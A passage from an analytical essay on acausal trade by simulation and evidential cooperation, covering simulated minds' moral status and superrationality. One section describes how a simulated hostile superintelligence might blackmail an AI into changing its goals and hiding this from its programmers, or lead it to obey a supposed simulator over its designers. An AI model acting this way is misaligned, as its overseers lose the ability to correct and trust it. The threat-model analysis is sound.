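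Kovařík and colleagues warn that when agents share their source code, a partner might supply fake code or change the code afterwards. B can't send A anything, so it can't give A a forged copy, but the real B could still change after the point where A's simulation ends.

B might also alter itself to care far more about something, such as paperclips, in the hope of getting more of it. This could work because two civilizations dividing the gains from trade need some way to compare how much each of them values an outcome. An accurate simulation wouldn't expose this, because the altered B really would have those values. A would need to examine how B acquired them and decide in advance not to reward preferences adopted as a bargaining tactic.

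### Simulated minds that influence the simulator

A sufficiently capable B could try to influence more than A's decision about paperclips. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences*, a page on a former website about mathematics and AI alignment, describes the dangers of modeling such minds. An AI that does so might in effect be running a hostile superintelligence inside itself. The simulated mind might find a way to affect the outside world, or blackmail the AI into changing its goals and hiding the change from its programmers. The AI might also come to believe that it was probably in a simulation, and that the true causes of its experiences were whatever the distant superintelligence wanted them to be.

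This last possibility matters most for an AI whose goals depend on what it thinks is really happening. Suppose its designers tell it to obey whoever truly controls its surroundings. If it decides it is probably in a simulation, it may conclude it should obey the simulator. Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* recommends that at least some safeguards work through direct signals, such as a switch. Distant minds can't control what the AI believes about such a signal, because humans can press the switch themselves.

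Both pages recommend that early AI systems not think about distant superintelligences at all. Arbital concedes that this would be difficult, because an AI might naturally think about aliens when asked, for example, why humans haven't found any. But it argues that no known task requires an AI to model distant superintelligences, except tasks for an AI meant to act on its own authority.

A commenter on the page found the danger of simulating a hostile superintelligence unconvincing, arguing that an AI with enough computing power to run such a mind would probably also be working out how to think safely. The AI would need a good sense of its own vulnerabilities, but the commenter thought designers would have to solve that problem anyway. The commenter also worried that strange warnings would lead AI researchers to dismiss more serious ones. The reply was that designers might deliberately build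 a powerful AI that used only a fraction of its abilities. A hostile mind inside it could be smaller than the AI and still be dangerous, because it would have no such restraint.

A civilization that wants to trade by simulation can't follow the advice to avoid modelling distant minds, but it can limit how much information it takes from a simulation. FairBot only needs to learn whether its simulated opponent cooperates, which is one bit. If A's computer outputs only this bit, and A uses it only to decide whether to make paperclips, B can at most trick A into making them for nothing, losing A 1 in the running example. If A reads n bits, B could steer it towards any of 2^n responses, which is more than a million for 20 bits.

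The limit works only if the computer has no security flaw that lets the simulation affect anything else. It also rules out negotiations in which A reads B's proposals in detail, such as those Alexander imagines between two players who can simulate each other perfectly. A would have to choose the terms in advance and would miss some good trades.

### The malign universal prior

Distant minds might also influence a reasoner that never set out to simulate them. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made this argument in 2016 about the *universal prior*, an idealised way of predicting the future. It considers every computer program that could have produced the observations so far and predicts by a weighted vote among them. A program n bits long gets a weight of 2^−n, so shorter programs count for more.

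Christiano's argument has roughly four steps.

1. Some short programs describe universes with simple laws, and life may evolve in a few of them and build very powerful computers.
2. Civilizations there might work out that reasoners in other universes rely on the universal prior for important decisions, and might want to influence those decisions.
3. Each civilization could write predictions of a reasoner's observations in some conspicuous place in its own universe. A short program that ran that universe and read out the contents of that place would then be one of the programs with a vote.
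4. The civilization would make its predictions accurate for long enough to gain the reasoner's trust, and then change them at a crucial moment to get the decision it wanted.

These predictions would have much influence only if the program producing them were about as short as the honest one. The honest program has to describe the reasoner's universe and pick out the reasoner from everything else in it. The manipulators can concentrate on the few reasoners who are about to make important decisions. Suppose the honest program uses 100 bits to pick out the reasoner, while the manipulators need 20 bits to choose among a million important targets. Even if the rest of the manipulators' program were 60 bits longer, the whole program would be 20 bits shorter than the honest one and have about a million times its weight.

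One objection to the argument is that no computer can calculate the universal prior exactly, and a practical version would probably penalise slow programs as well as long ones. A program that runs a whole universe until its inhabitants simulate someone else's would be extremely slow. A defender could answer that a powerful reasoner might work out what such programs would predict without running them, as Critch expects civilizations to reason about each other.

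The manipulators would also have to predict every observation correctly until they chose to deceive, because a single error would eliminate their program. That could require a detailed simulation of the reasoner's world, which might be impossible in a universe with simpler laws or less energy. Rival civilizations might push the same prediction in different directions and partly cancel each other out, although they could also agree to cooperate. As with threats, manipulators would gain nothing from a reasoner they expected to ignore them.

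Given these objections, the argument is more convincing as a criticism of the universal prior than as a prediction about real reasoners. The argument still applies to the first step of A's trade, in which A estimates how probable different civilizations are. If A favours simple hypotheses and doesn't ask who might benefit from its conclusions, it could give too much weight to civilizations that want its attention.

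An alien message that contained a program would raise the same worry more directly. The sender chooses every bit of the message and could include a mind designed to influence whoever ran it, whereas a hostile B that A invents comes from A's own guesses. Decoding a message is safer than running a program, but the difference shrinks if the message is so complicated that A has to follow the sender's instructions to read it. A could store the message without running it, or let it affect only a single yes-or-no decision, but would then learn much less from it.

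## The moral status of simulated counterparties

To find out whether B will tend animals, A may have to simulate B's inhabitants in so much detail that the simulated inhabitants have minds of their own. They might suffer while the simulation runs, and they cease to exist when A has its answer and uses the computer for something else. Bostrom called this kind of harm *mind crime* in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of the passage, gives the example of an AI that simulates humans to learn about their psychology and then quickly destroys them. An AI might also create such minds to blackmail someone, or to make creatures outside the computer unsure whether they are simulated themselves. A trade with a causal reasoner also depends on this uncertainty.

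Arbital's *Mindcrime* describes several ways this could happen by accident, including an AI simulating alien civilizations that might be simulating it, as A does. Arbital points out that a model can be a person without being the person it represents. A simulation of B could therefore contain people whom A can wrong, even if it is too inaccurate to base a trade on or too crude to fool anyone inside it.

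### How many minds a simulator might create

Suppose A simulates a million civilizations, each with ten billion inhabitants. That makes 10^16 minds, or 100,000 for every human who has ever lived, using Bostrom's figure of 100 billion. A FairBot that stops with a probability of 1 percent starts a chain of 99 nested simulations on average, which would bring the total to about 10^18 if each one contained a whole civilization. With a stopping probability of 2/3, the chain averages half a simulation, and the total falls to 5 × 10^15.

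Computing power wouldn't keep the number of simulated counterparties small. The planet-sized computer in Bostrom's 2003 paper could simulate a year of life for 10^16 human minds in about 0.03 seconds. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively hold that speed makes no difference to how much a mind experiences, in which case a simulated mind could still experience a full year of misery in that time.

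Some people might accept this for the sake of a larger good. Arbital mentions the option of ignoring mind crime until humanity spreads to the stars, because the harm before then would be small compared with what the future could hold. In *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), Yudkowsky grants that someone could make the same argument about an AI that killed a few trillion simulated people, but replies that the wrong would still be enormous in absolute terms. He argues that anyone who would balk at killing a million people with a nuclear weapon should balk at this too.

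### Whether simulated minds would be conscious

Functionalists would expect an accurate simulation of a conscious mind to be conscious, because they think a mind is what its processes do. Bostrom and Shulman agree, at least for sufficiently faithful simulations of human brains. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose a Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, which holds that two beings that work in the same way and have the same experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. They think rejecting this principle would be similar to racism.

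The principle leaves open whether a computer could be conscious. It applies only once someone has established that the simulated B has the same experiences as the original. Under a companion principle, how a being came to exist is also irrelevant, so A couldn't excuse itself by saying that it created the simulated B only to answer a question.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts that computation is enough for consciousness and argues that consciousness depends on being a living organism in his 2025 article *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. He considers conscious AI unlikely on current trends, but more plausible if AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. He again argues that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation in his January 2026 essay *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*.

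People who share these doubts often point out that a simulated hurricane gets nobody wet. In a discussion of the forum post *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness*, one commenter answered that a simulated calculator really does add numbers, because simulating a computation means carrying it out. This reply applies to consciousness only if consciousness is a kind of computation. Another commenter agreed about calculators but hadn't seen a compelling argument that consciousness is like them.

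Seth's view gives A the most reassurance if B is a biological civilization. Even then, a simulation of B's bodies as well as its brains would copy many of the processes of life, and people could disagree about whether that made it alive in the relevant sense. If B consists of digital minds, a simulation could do everything the original does on the same kind of computer, so any doubt about whether the simulated B is conscious applies equally to the B that A hopes to trade with.

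B's indifference to its own simulated fate wouldn't settle the matter either, because B might want only real paperclips and still be capable of pain. Kovařík and colleagues assume that simulated agents care only about their effect on the real world, but they take no position on whether events in a simulation matter in themselves. They note that the philosopher David Chalmers thinks people should care about what happens in virtual worlds.

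### Moral status without consciousness

Philosophers call a being a *moral patient* if its interests matter for its own sake. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out that a conscious system might not be one, for example if none of its experiences felt good or bad. Some philosophers think a being could be a moral patient without being conscious, perhaps because it has a stake in its own survival.

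McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, assumes *sentientism*, the view that a being is a moral patient if and only if it has experiences that feel good or bad. McClelland suggests that we can act responsibly without knowing whether an AI is conscious by asking whether any of its states would feel good or bad if it were. This is unusually easy to answer for a faithful simulation, because if fear or pain affects what B decides, A has to reproduce the states that play those roles, and they would feel bad if the simulation were conscious.

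Other views rest moral status on agency or preferences. *Artificial Persons* (2026) surveys several of them, including Ladak's view that an AI whose preferences and goals are complex enough may matter morally even if it isn't conscious. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) gives a reason to take such views seriously. If consciousness is a particular state of the brain, as some physicalists believe, it would resemble many brain states that aren't conscious, and it would be hard to see why moral status should depend on that state alone.

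These views give A more reason for concern than Seth's view gives it for reassurance. A runs the simulation to learn what B prefers and how B chooses, so almost any simulation good enough to do this will contain something that has preferences and makes choices. A might still get a useful prediction from a model that lacks B's capacity for pain, but not from one that lacks B's preferences.

In *The Interests of Digital Minds*, Bostrom imagines two pest exterminators who have sealed a building and are about to release the poison. One hears what might be knocking or might be the wind, and the other argues that because they can't be sure, they should start fumigating. If A sees even a 1 percent chance that its simulated minds are conscious, and it simulates 10^16 of them, the expected number of conscious minds is 10^14.

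### What a simulator would owe them

Bostrom and Shulman propose that designers give digital minds lives that are good almost all the time. A has less freedom than a designer, because it needs the simulated B to make the same decision as the real one. If B looks after animals because its people remember a famine, a simulation without the famine may predict B's decision wrongly. A could start the simulation after the famine with the memories already in place, so that nobody in it goes hungry. But A would have to work out, without simulating the famine, what its survivors would remember.

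The simulation may also contain B's animals, which A has particular reason to care about. If A simulates them in full, every simulation in which B neglects its animals adds neglected animals to the world. If only 1 percent of possible partners cooperate, this could happen in 99 of every 100 simulations. This harm is easier to avoid, since B's decision depends on what its people notice about the animals rather than what the animals feel. A could simulate only the animals' appearance and behaviour, as long as doing so didn't require simulating a mind.

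Consent is harder to arrange. Bostrom and Shulman think nobody should make an AI work without its informed consent if it can give consent. A can't send B a request, and it can't ask the simulated B without first starting the simulation. Asking would also reveal to the simulated B that it isn't the original, so its decision about the animals would be poor evidence of what the real B will do. A could instead wait until the simulated B has decided, then explain to the simulation's inhabitants what has happened and ask whether they want to continue. This wouldn't spoil the prediction, because nobody in the simulation would learn the truth before the decision.

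A might also argue that B has in effect consented by simulating other civilizations itself. That may be a fair reply to B's leaders, but most of the ten billion inhabitants may have had no say. Bostrom and Shulman warn that even real consent doesn't always protect digital minds, since someone could design them to consent to anything. They therefore advise against creating minds that will probably be miserable, even if those minds would be glad to exist.

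When a simulation ends, A has to decide what to do with the minds in it. Arbital's introduction to the subject describes stopping and erasing a conscious program as murder. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) leaves open whether destroying an AI that is a moral patient would be like killing an animal, and what it would mean to switch one off temporarily. Bostrom and Shulman think a mind can survive a move from one computer to another, much as a person can survive a coma. On that view, pausing a simulation needn't kill anyone, as long as someone later resumes it.

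Bostrom and Shulman recommend saving the final state of the most advanced AI systems whenever a run ends, and suggest that around 0.1 percent of the budget for running an AI might be a reasonable amount to spend on storage. If that is too expensive, they would save enough information to reconstruct the final state exactly. For A, this could mean keeping only the program, the starting conditions and the random numbers. But A might then have to rerun the whole simulation to recover the final state. Bostrom and Shulman also hold that two runs of a program produce twice as much experience as one, so the rerun would repeat any suffering in the original run, which saving the final state would avoid.

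### Whether exact copies count

The claim that two runs contain twice as much experience comes from an earlier argument about brains. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) considers two brains in exactly the same conscious state. According to *Duplication*, there are two experiences that feel the same, while according to *Unification*, there is one experience with two physical bases.

Bostrom rejects Unification partly because it implies that copying a brain in agony would add no pain to the world, and that torturing someone would be less wrong, or not wrong at all, if an exact copy of the resulting brain state already existed somewhere. In an infinite universe, every possible human brain state probably exists somewhere, so under Unification nobody could cause any pain.

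The other main argument for counting identical experiences separately concerns evidence. The faint radiation that fills space is about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, but in an infinite universe some observers will mistakenly measure it as 3.1. People can trust their own measurements because correct ones are far more common. If identical experiences counted only once, each possible experience would occur exactly once, and mistaken measurements would be as common as correct ones.

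If Unification is true, a perfect simulation of a civilization that exists would add no suffering, because the same experiences are already taking place elsewhere, but a simulation of one that exists nowhere would add a great deal. A would therefore do more harm when it guessed wrongly about which civilizations exist, and in an infinite universe it might do no harm at all. Bostrom's argument about pain seems to me a good reason not to excuse A's simulations on these grounds.

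*The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, a forum post by Wei Dai, supports the opposite view from Bostrom's, though it wasn't written as a reply to him. Dai imagines that all humans live in a simulation that runs in 100 identical copies, and that its operators are almost out of money. They can keep one copy for certain and shut down the other 99, or take a gamble with a 1 percent chance of keeping all 100 and a 99 percent chance of losing them all. Each option saves one copy on average, so someone who gives every copy full value should be indifferent. Dai would keep one copy for certain, because extra identical copies seem to add little as long as one survives.

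A commenter replied that human intuitions evolved where nobody could be copied, so they may be a poor guide to copying. The commenter also thought indifference more reasonable if someone else was certain to keep another 50 copies running. Dai's preference may therefore reflect a wish to avoid extinction more than a belief that copies don't matter. The preference is also about keeping good lives going, and gives less reason to think that a second copy of someone in agony is harmless.

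*The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* explores the more radical objection that the number of physical copies isn't well defined and so can't matter. Bostrom's paper contains a possible answer, based on a computer whose wires are all split lengthwise, with insulation slid between the halves. Bostrom argues that a second stream of experience appears when the two halves could respond differently to different inputs. If the insulation is unreliable, there may be a fractional amount of extra experience. The amount of experience can matter morally even if it is hard to measure or falls between one and two streams.

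If copies count morally, A has a reason not to run more simulations than it needs. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) treats each running instance of an AI as a separate subject, though instances that share information might form a larger whole. If B is a causal reasoner that cares only about the real world, running ten simulations of it instead of one makes it no more likely to accept a bad bargain, so the other nine may do harm without improving B's incentive. Reusing stored results, as Cooper and colleagues suggest for nested simulations, reduces the number of minds as well as the computation.

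### Testing whether a program is a person

Yudkowsky's proposed safeguard is a *nonperson predicate*, a test an AI could use to identify programs it can safely run. The test needs only two outputs, "definitely not a person" and "don't know". It can return "don't know" for any number of harmless programs, but it must never return "definitely not a person" for a program that is a person. A test that always returned "don't know" would meet this requirement but be useless. Yudkowsky admitted that he had no test better than trivial ones like this.

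Arbital explains why a better test would be hard to write. The test can't declare a whole class of programs safe if some of them could imitate any computer, because one of those might compute a person. Even a model of stars and planets moving under gravity could in principle imitate any computer. If the test blocks the obvious ways to model people, an AI still optimizing for accurate predictions may find a loophole and create a person in a way nobody anticipated. The test must also reach its answer without running the program, because running it might create the mind the test is meant to detect.

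Humans could ask an AI to write the test for them, but Yudkowsky worries that the AI would have to simulate people thinking about consciousness to find out what they meant by it. A commenter on Arbital found this implausible, arguing that an AI might learn to predict roughly which programs people would object to long before it could simulate anyone, and that it could avoid the doubtful cases or ask about them. Yudkowsky thought that answering such deep questions well might involve trillions of simulated people.

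The commenter's suggestion seems workable for most programs, but A's are unusual because they are meant to reproduce the processes by which minds reach decisions, so most of them would be doubtful cases. A good test would also never clear a full simulation of B if B's inhabitants are people. A would have to give up its most accurate simulations, although the test wouldn't make the ones it cleared any less accurate.

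*When Should We Protect AI?* starts from scepticism and calls for more protection as different kinds of evidence for consciousness accumulate. This is easier to apply than requiring proof that a simulation isn't conscious, but it might let A run a great many simulations before the evidence was strong enough to justify stopping it.

### Coarse models and partial simulations

A could use a model too coarse to be conscious. It might calculate how likely inhabitants of B in general are to take each action, instead of simulating one particular inhabitant in detail. Efficient models may often work this way, according to Arbital. Yudkowsky objects that nobody knows whether this would prevent consciousness. An element that a programmer has labelled "abstract" is still part of a working system, which might be conscious as a whole.

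A coarse model is likely to be less accurate, but this matters less when b is much larger than c. People already know how to build coarse models of some agents. Shapira and colleagues, for example, built a predictor of AI negotiators. But nobody can yet certify that a more detailed model is still coarse enough to contain no one.

A coarse model may also take away a causal reasoner's motive to cooperate, if Neal is right that such a model contains no one the reasoner could be. The trade would then depend on simulating someone the reasoner could be, which is also what makes the simulation morally risky. This conflict doesn't arise with an evidential reasoner, since A can trade with it using a table of statistics.

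A could also simulate only the people who make B's decision. If each of a million civilizations leaves the matter to a council of 1,000, A needs to run 10^9 minds instead of 10^16. Everyone else could be what Bostrom calls "shadow-people", simulated just well enough that the council members notice nothing suspicious. Bostrom doubts whether something could behave exactly like a person without being conscious, and isn't sure how much computation shadow-people would save.

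Simulating only a civilization's decision-makers in detail, and everyone else crudely, would lose little accuracy if the decision were made by a council that met in isolation. The loss would be large if the council's members spent every evening arguing with their families, because crudely simulated relatives might change the council's decision or reveal to its members that they are in a simulation. If a billion inhabitants debate the matter, simulating only the decision-makers still means simulating a billion minds for each civilization. Nobody has shown how to build simplified people who are convincing and be sure they aren't conscious.

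If B left the decision to an isolated program like those in Cecile's donation scheme, A would not have to simulate anyone at the moment of decision. Programmers already know how to write such programs, and A could use a coarse model to predict whether B would obey one. A civilization that wants to trade but doesn't want others to simulate its inhabitants therefore has a good reason to let such a program decide.

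A could also avoid modelling other minds in detail, an option that LessWrong's *Mindcrime* raises for AI systems with limited tasks. That would prevent this kind of mind crime, but A would have to give up trade by full simulation.

### Being simulated as payment or injury

Being simulated could be good or bad for B, though the trade as described so far assumes it is neither. Bostrom and Shulman point out that what is good for a digital mind can differ greatly from what is good for a human. A civilization that wants as many happy minds like its own as possible might welcome being simulated, while one that regards the end of each simulation as ten billion deaths would consider it a harm.

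If B values being simulated, A can use simulations as payment. They affect B's choice only if they depend on it, since B gets the benefit of an unconditional simulation whether or not it tends animals. Suppose A promises to continue a simulation happily for a long time if the simulated B cooperates, and each instance of B values its own continuation at w. With one simulation and equal credence in being either instance, B should cooperate if

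b + w > c.

Paperclips worth 0.5 to B wouldn't justify giving up 1, but paperclips plus a continuation worth 0.6 would. With n simulations that divide the paperclips but each receive a full continuation, the condition becomes b + n·w > c. A can now make a bad bargain attractive by running more simulations, which it couldn't do when B cared only about the real world. A threat to make simulated minds suffer would also become stronger with more simulations.

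If being simulated is harmful, the harm can outweigh the gains from trade. Suppose each simulation of a civilization harms that civilization by h, and A and B both run FairBots with a 1 percent chance of stopping. Their two chains together contain an average of 99 simulations of each civilization. Each side gains b − c = 2 from the exchange, so both end up better off only if h is below 2/99, or about 0.02. With a stopping probability of 2/3, each civilization is simulated 0.5 times on average, and the limit rises to 4.

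B can't avoid the injury by refusing to trade, because A has already simulated B by the time B refuses. A could protect B by first using a coarse model to predict whether B would object to a full simulation, and running one only if B wouldn't. Mistakes would matter more here than in the exchange of paperclips, because a civilization that A wrongly judged to be willing would be injured even if no trade followed.

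A may also care about the simulated minds for their own sake, in which case it should count any harm to them against the simulation. A simulation is most valuable when about a third of possible partners cooperate, so A can then accept a fair amount of harm and still gain by its own values. When only 1 percent cooperate, even slight harm would make the simulation a mistake, so searching for rare partners is hardest to justify for civilizations that care about minds elsewhere.

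Others may judge A by how it treats the minds it creates. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that if other civilizations consist largely of advanced digital minds, they may judge humanity partly by how it treats early digital minds, so humans have a practical as well as a moral reason to treat those early minds well. B could add a similar condition to its policy and tend animals for A only if A spares its simulated civilizations from suffering and saves them afterwards. To check, B would have to keep simulating A after A had its answer, including at least some of what A then did with its simulated minds.

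Suppose A must give up an extra g to treat its simulated minds well. If A is a causal reasoner that cares only about the real world, and thinks it is equally likely to be the original or the instance B is watching, it should meet B's demand if b > c + g. In the running example, A would give up up to 2 more to treat them well, twice what it gives up to make paperclips. A partner that didn't care about simulated minds would give A no such incentive.

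## How this differs from cooperation based on similar reasoning

A and B might also cooperate without simulating anyone. Suppose A knows that B thinks about such choices much as A does. Then A's decision to make paperclips is evidence that B has decided to tend animals, and a decision to keep its metal would be evidence that B has not. A makes the paperclips because it expects animals to be better off if it does. This is *correlation-based cooperation*, which relies only on the tendency of agents who reason alike to choose alike.

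### Hofstadter's letter

Hofstadter (1985) gives the classic statement of the idea in *Metamagical Themas*, a collection of magazine columns. Hofstadter wrote to twenty friends and asked each to reply with C to cooperate or D to defect. The reply counted as that person's move in a separate prisoner's dilemma with each of the other nineteen, for real money. Two cooperators would get $3 each and two defectors $1 each. If one cooperated and the other defected, the defector would get $5 and the cooperator nothing. Each person would therefore get $57 if everyone sent C and $19 if everyone sent D.

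Hofstadter argued that a valid argument must convince everyone who follows it. A schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, though neither influences the other. Similarly, if reason alone decides between C and D, all twenty players will send the same letter. They will choose C, because each player gets $57 if everyone sends C and only $19 if everyone sends D. Hofstadter called players superrational if they reason this way and count on the others to do so too.

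Fourteen of the friends defected and six cooperated, which gave the defectors $43 each and the cooperators $15. Some of the cooperators didn't rely on Hofstadter's argument. One tossed a coin, and another didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector. The result suggests that clever people don't reliably find or accept the argument. It doesn't refute the argument, which applies only to players who know that they think alike.

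Oesterheld believes that this condition rarely holds on Earth, where people usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide. But a large enough universe probably contains a vast number of agents that reason alike, want different things and can never find out what the others have done. The idea is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) when applied to such agents. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) did some of the research, but ECL is not currently one of its priorities, according to CLR's *Overview*.

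### Whether anyone is watching

Kovařík and colleagues say the main difference is why the agents cooperate. In trade by simulation, B cooperates because A may be observing its choice, though in an unusual way. Cooperation based on correlation involves no observation. The two choices are linked directly but not causally, so the argument for cooperating generally works only for someone who would take one box in Newcomb's problem.

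Many philosophers wouldn't cooperate just because the other party reasons similarly. Oesterheld cites a survey on Newcomb's problem in which about 30 percent of professional philosophers favoured taking both boxes and about 20 percent favoured taking one, with specialists in decision theory especially likely to take both. No experiment could settle the disagreement, because if someone cooperates with an exact copy of themselves and ends up richer, a causal reasoner will answer that the copy would have cooperated anyway and that defecting would have paid even more.

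Causal reasoners can take part in ECL to a limited extent. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, the universe continually splits into branches that contain near-copies of everyone. A causal reasoner can affect the copies that don't exist yet by committing itself now, so Oesterheld thinks it has a reason to commit to cooperating with them. But B isn't a future copy of A, so A can't affect B this way.

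Trade by simulation avoids the dispute over Newcomb's problem, though not the one over self-locating uncertainty.

### One case worked both ways

Let *r* be the rise in the chance that B cooperates if A does. If B cooperates with probability x when A cooperates and y when A defects, then r = x − y. For an evidential reasoner, cooperating is worth x·b − c and defecting is worth y·b, so A should cooperate if

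r·b > c.

In the running example, r must be above 1/3.

Suppose A thinks there is a 70 percent chance that B will choose as A does, whichever way A chooses. Then r is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The expected value of cooperating is 0.7 × 3 − 1 = 1.1, and the expected value of defecting is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. An evidential reasoner therefore cooperates, expecting to get 0.2 more than by defecting. A causal reasoner defects because it expects cooperating to leave it 1 worse off.

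Now suppose that B thinks nothing like A but predicts A by simulation, is right 70 percent of the time, and does whatever it predicts A will do. An evidential reasoner gets the same figures as before, because the accuracy condition, (t − f)·b > c, has the same form as r·b > c. But a causal reasoner may now cooperate. If B in effect runs a perfect simulation 40 percent of the time and ignores A otherwise, a causal thirder gives a credence of 0.4/1.4, or about 29 percent, to being the simulated instance, which is above the 25 percent it needs to cooperate.

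B has to do much more in trade by simulation than in cooperation based on similar reasoning, where A and B only have to reason alike and know that they do. B has to learn enough about A to simulate it, keep the simulated A from noticing that it is in a simulation, and have a reason to reward A after seeing the result.

### Many weak correlations

A correlation of 1/3 with a civilization that nobody has seen is a lot to expect. Oesterheld argues that a large number of agents can make up for weak correlations. If A's cooperation raises the probability that each of a billion agents cooperates by 1 percentage point, A can expect 10 million more cooperators.

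But A's choice is also evidence about agents who share its values, and when they cooperate, they give up something A values. Suppose N civilizations, including A, care about animals and N others care about paperclips. If A cooperates, the probability that each of the others cooperates is higher by r. By A's values, the paperclip-lovers' help is worth N·r·b, while A gives up c and the other animal-lovers together give up (N − 1)·r·c. If r is 1 percent, cooperating becomes worthwhile in the running example when N reaches 50. When N is 1,000, A expects a gain of 30 and a loss of about 11.

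For very large N, what A gives up itself hardly matters, as *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* points out in a more general model. If r is the same for everyone, it then drops out, and the condition is just b > c. If A correlates more strongly with agents who share its values, the condition becomes

r(others)·b > r(same values)·c.

In the running example, A's correlation with the paperclip-lovers must be more than a third as strong as its correlation with the animal-lovers.

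This makes one objection to ECL more precise. The objection is that A may correlate only with near-copies of itself, which mostly want what A wants and so have nothing to trade. Oesterheld replies that a decision theory doesn't determine an agent's goals, so agents with very different goals can reason about cooperation in the same way. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that the correlations are close enough in strength.

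Another worry is that some agents might tend to do the opposite of what A does. Oesterheld thinks such agents would be rare, and there is a limit to how common they can be. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of a third agent, then A and the third agent always do the same thing.

### Comparing the two in practice

| | Trade by simulation | Correlation-based cooperation |
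|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Agents with great computing power, including causal reasoners | Perhaps even humans, but few causal reasoners |
| Computing needed | Anything from one small program to whole civilizations | Very little |
| Checking the partner | A watches a simulated B | None |
| Learning more about the partner | Makes predictions better | Can remove the reason to cooperate |
| Threats | A serious danger | Probably a smaller one |
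| Very different minds | Possible, if A can predict them | Only if they reason alike about cooperation |

A player may be tempted to cheat because nobody is checking, but he should expect that if he does, the others will too. In Oesterheld's example, a player called Dennis decides that the rational policy for everyone is "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". His reason for the exception is that it benefits him, and a player called Dana has the same kind of reason to make an exception for Dana.

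Cooperation based on similar reasoning also doesn't require partners to repay each other. Suppose A can help only B, B can help only C, and C can help only A. A simulator that helped only those who would help it in return would help no one. If all three reason alike, A can help B and take this as evidence that C is helping A.

### What happens when agents learn more

Oesterheld uses a story about a game like Hofstadter's to show how information can destroy correlation-based cooperation. A player takes a postcard marked C to the post office. The postal worker, who has seen years of these games and can predict the answers almost perfectly, tells the player that 18 of the other 19 will defect. The player's own choice is now almost no evidence about theirs, so r falls to about zero and an evidential reasoner defects.

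It would have made no difference if he had told the player that everyone else would cooperate. Because he tells every player something similar, nearly all of them defect, and they would all have done better without his help. An updateless player could avoid this by sticking to the policy that seemed best before the conversation.

Real people show a similar pattern. In an experiment that Oesterheld cites, 97 percent of players defected when they knew the other player had defected, and 84 percent defected when they knew the other had cooperated. When they didn't know the other player's choice, only 63 percent defected. We would expect this if some people treat their own choice as evidence of the other player's, although psychologists usually explain it as irrationality.

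A causal reasoner that trades by simulation can learn anything about its partner and still have reason to cooperate, as long as it doesn't learn that it is itself the original rather than a simulation.

### Agreeing on terms without talking

When two agents simulate each other, each can find out by doing so what terms the other would accept, whereas agents that only reason alike have to settle on the same terms independently.

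In an example from *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5, and each can spend their units on either person's goals. Alice values every unit spent on her goals equally. Bob has diminishing returns, so x units spent on his goals in one place are worth √(2x) to him. If each spends everything on their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.2. If each instead spends 2 units on Bob's goals and the rest on Alice's, Alice gets 11 and Bob gets 4.

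Any amount between 1.25 and 2.5 units each would leave both better off, so they still have to choose one. The paper suggests the Nash bargaining solution, which many agents might independently choose. Here it comes to about 1.85 units each. If other civilizations preferred a different formula, everyone would miss some of the gains.

Threats could enter at this point because bargaining formulas need a starting point, and one way to choose it is to ask what each side could threaten. In one of the paper's games, a player who would get 3 without any deal gets only 2.5 from a compromise calculated this way, because the other could threaten an action that would leave the first player with −3. The paper shows that agents could consistently expect one another to choose this compromise. According to the paper, though, it is plausible that threats matter even less in ECL than in ordinary bargaining.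 Nobody sees anyone's commitments in correlation-based cooperation, and a participant in a forum discussion of ECL thought that a race to commit first hardly made sense there.

### Is there really a difference?

The forum participant spent hours trying to separate the two kinds of cooperation without finding a clear distinction. Their best attempt was that ECL uses the correlation between A's choice and B's choice, while trade by simulation uses the correlation between A's choice and B's prediction of A. B presumably has less control over its predictions than over its decisions, but this difference didn't seem fundamental to the participant.

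*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* finds "no principled distinction" between the two. To estimate r, A has to work out what a similar mind would do in a similar position, while B tries to do the same for A. Their reasoning leads to the same regress as nested simulations. A can't establish how B's choice depends on its own before deciding, because B is reasoning about what A is inclined to do. Oesterheld calls superrationality a special case of acausal trade in which the agents already know enough to infer the correlation without explicitly modeling each other.

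The forum participant also illustrated the difference with an example. If someone's choice were somehow evidence about whether a rock would fall, they could in principle practise ECL with the rock, but they couldn't trade with it by simulation, because a rock doesn't predict anything.

How much the distinction matters depends on the decision theory. For an evidential reasoner, r and t − f play the same role, and the differences are practical, such as computing and privacy. For a causal reasoner, the distinction can determine whether it cooperates or defects.

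### Mixed cases

Scott Buresh, one of Hofstadter's friends, unintentionally combined the two approaches. He used his own mind as a rough model of the other players. He found that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, so he correctly expected six or seven cooperators. He then calculated that defecting would pay about three times as much as cooperating, and defected. Hofstadter objected that Buresh's model didn't account for players like him going on to make the same calculation.

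The two approaches can also interfere with each other. Suppose A and B reason alike, and A runs an accurate simulation of B to make sure. A has then done to itself what the postal worker did to the player, because its own choice is no longer evidence about B. If A is an evidential reasoner that isn't updateless, it loses its original reason to cooperate and would need another, such as the chance that it is itself in a simulation. A could avoid this by using simulations only to find out which kinds of mind reason as it does, and stopping each simulation before it reaches a decision.

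Paul Almond, whose proposals Oesterheld discusses, suggests running simulations purely for their value as evidence. A civilization that would like to live in a simulation that treats its inhabitants well could run many such simulations itself. Doing so would be evidence that similar civilizations do the same, and therefore that it may already be living in one. The effect would be small if other civilizations were going to run enormous numbers of simulations anyway.

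### Do language models cooperate with their own kind?

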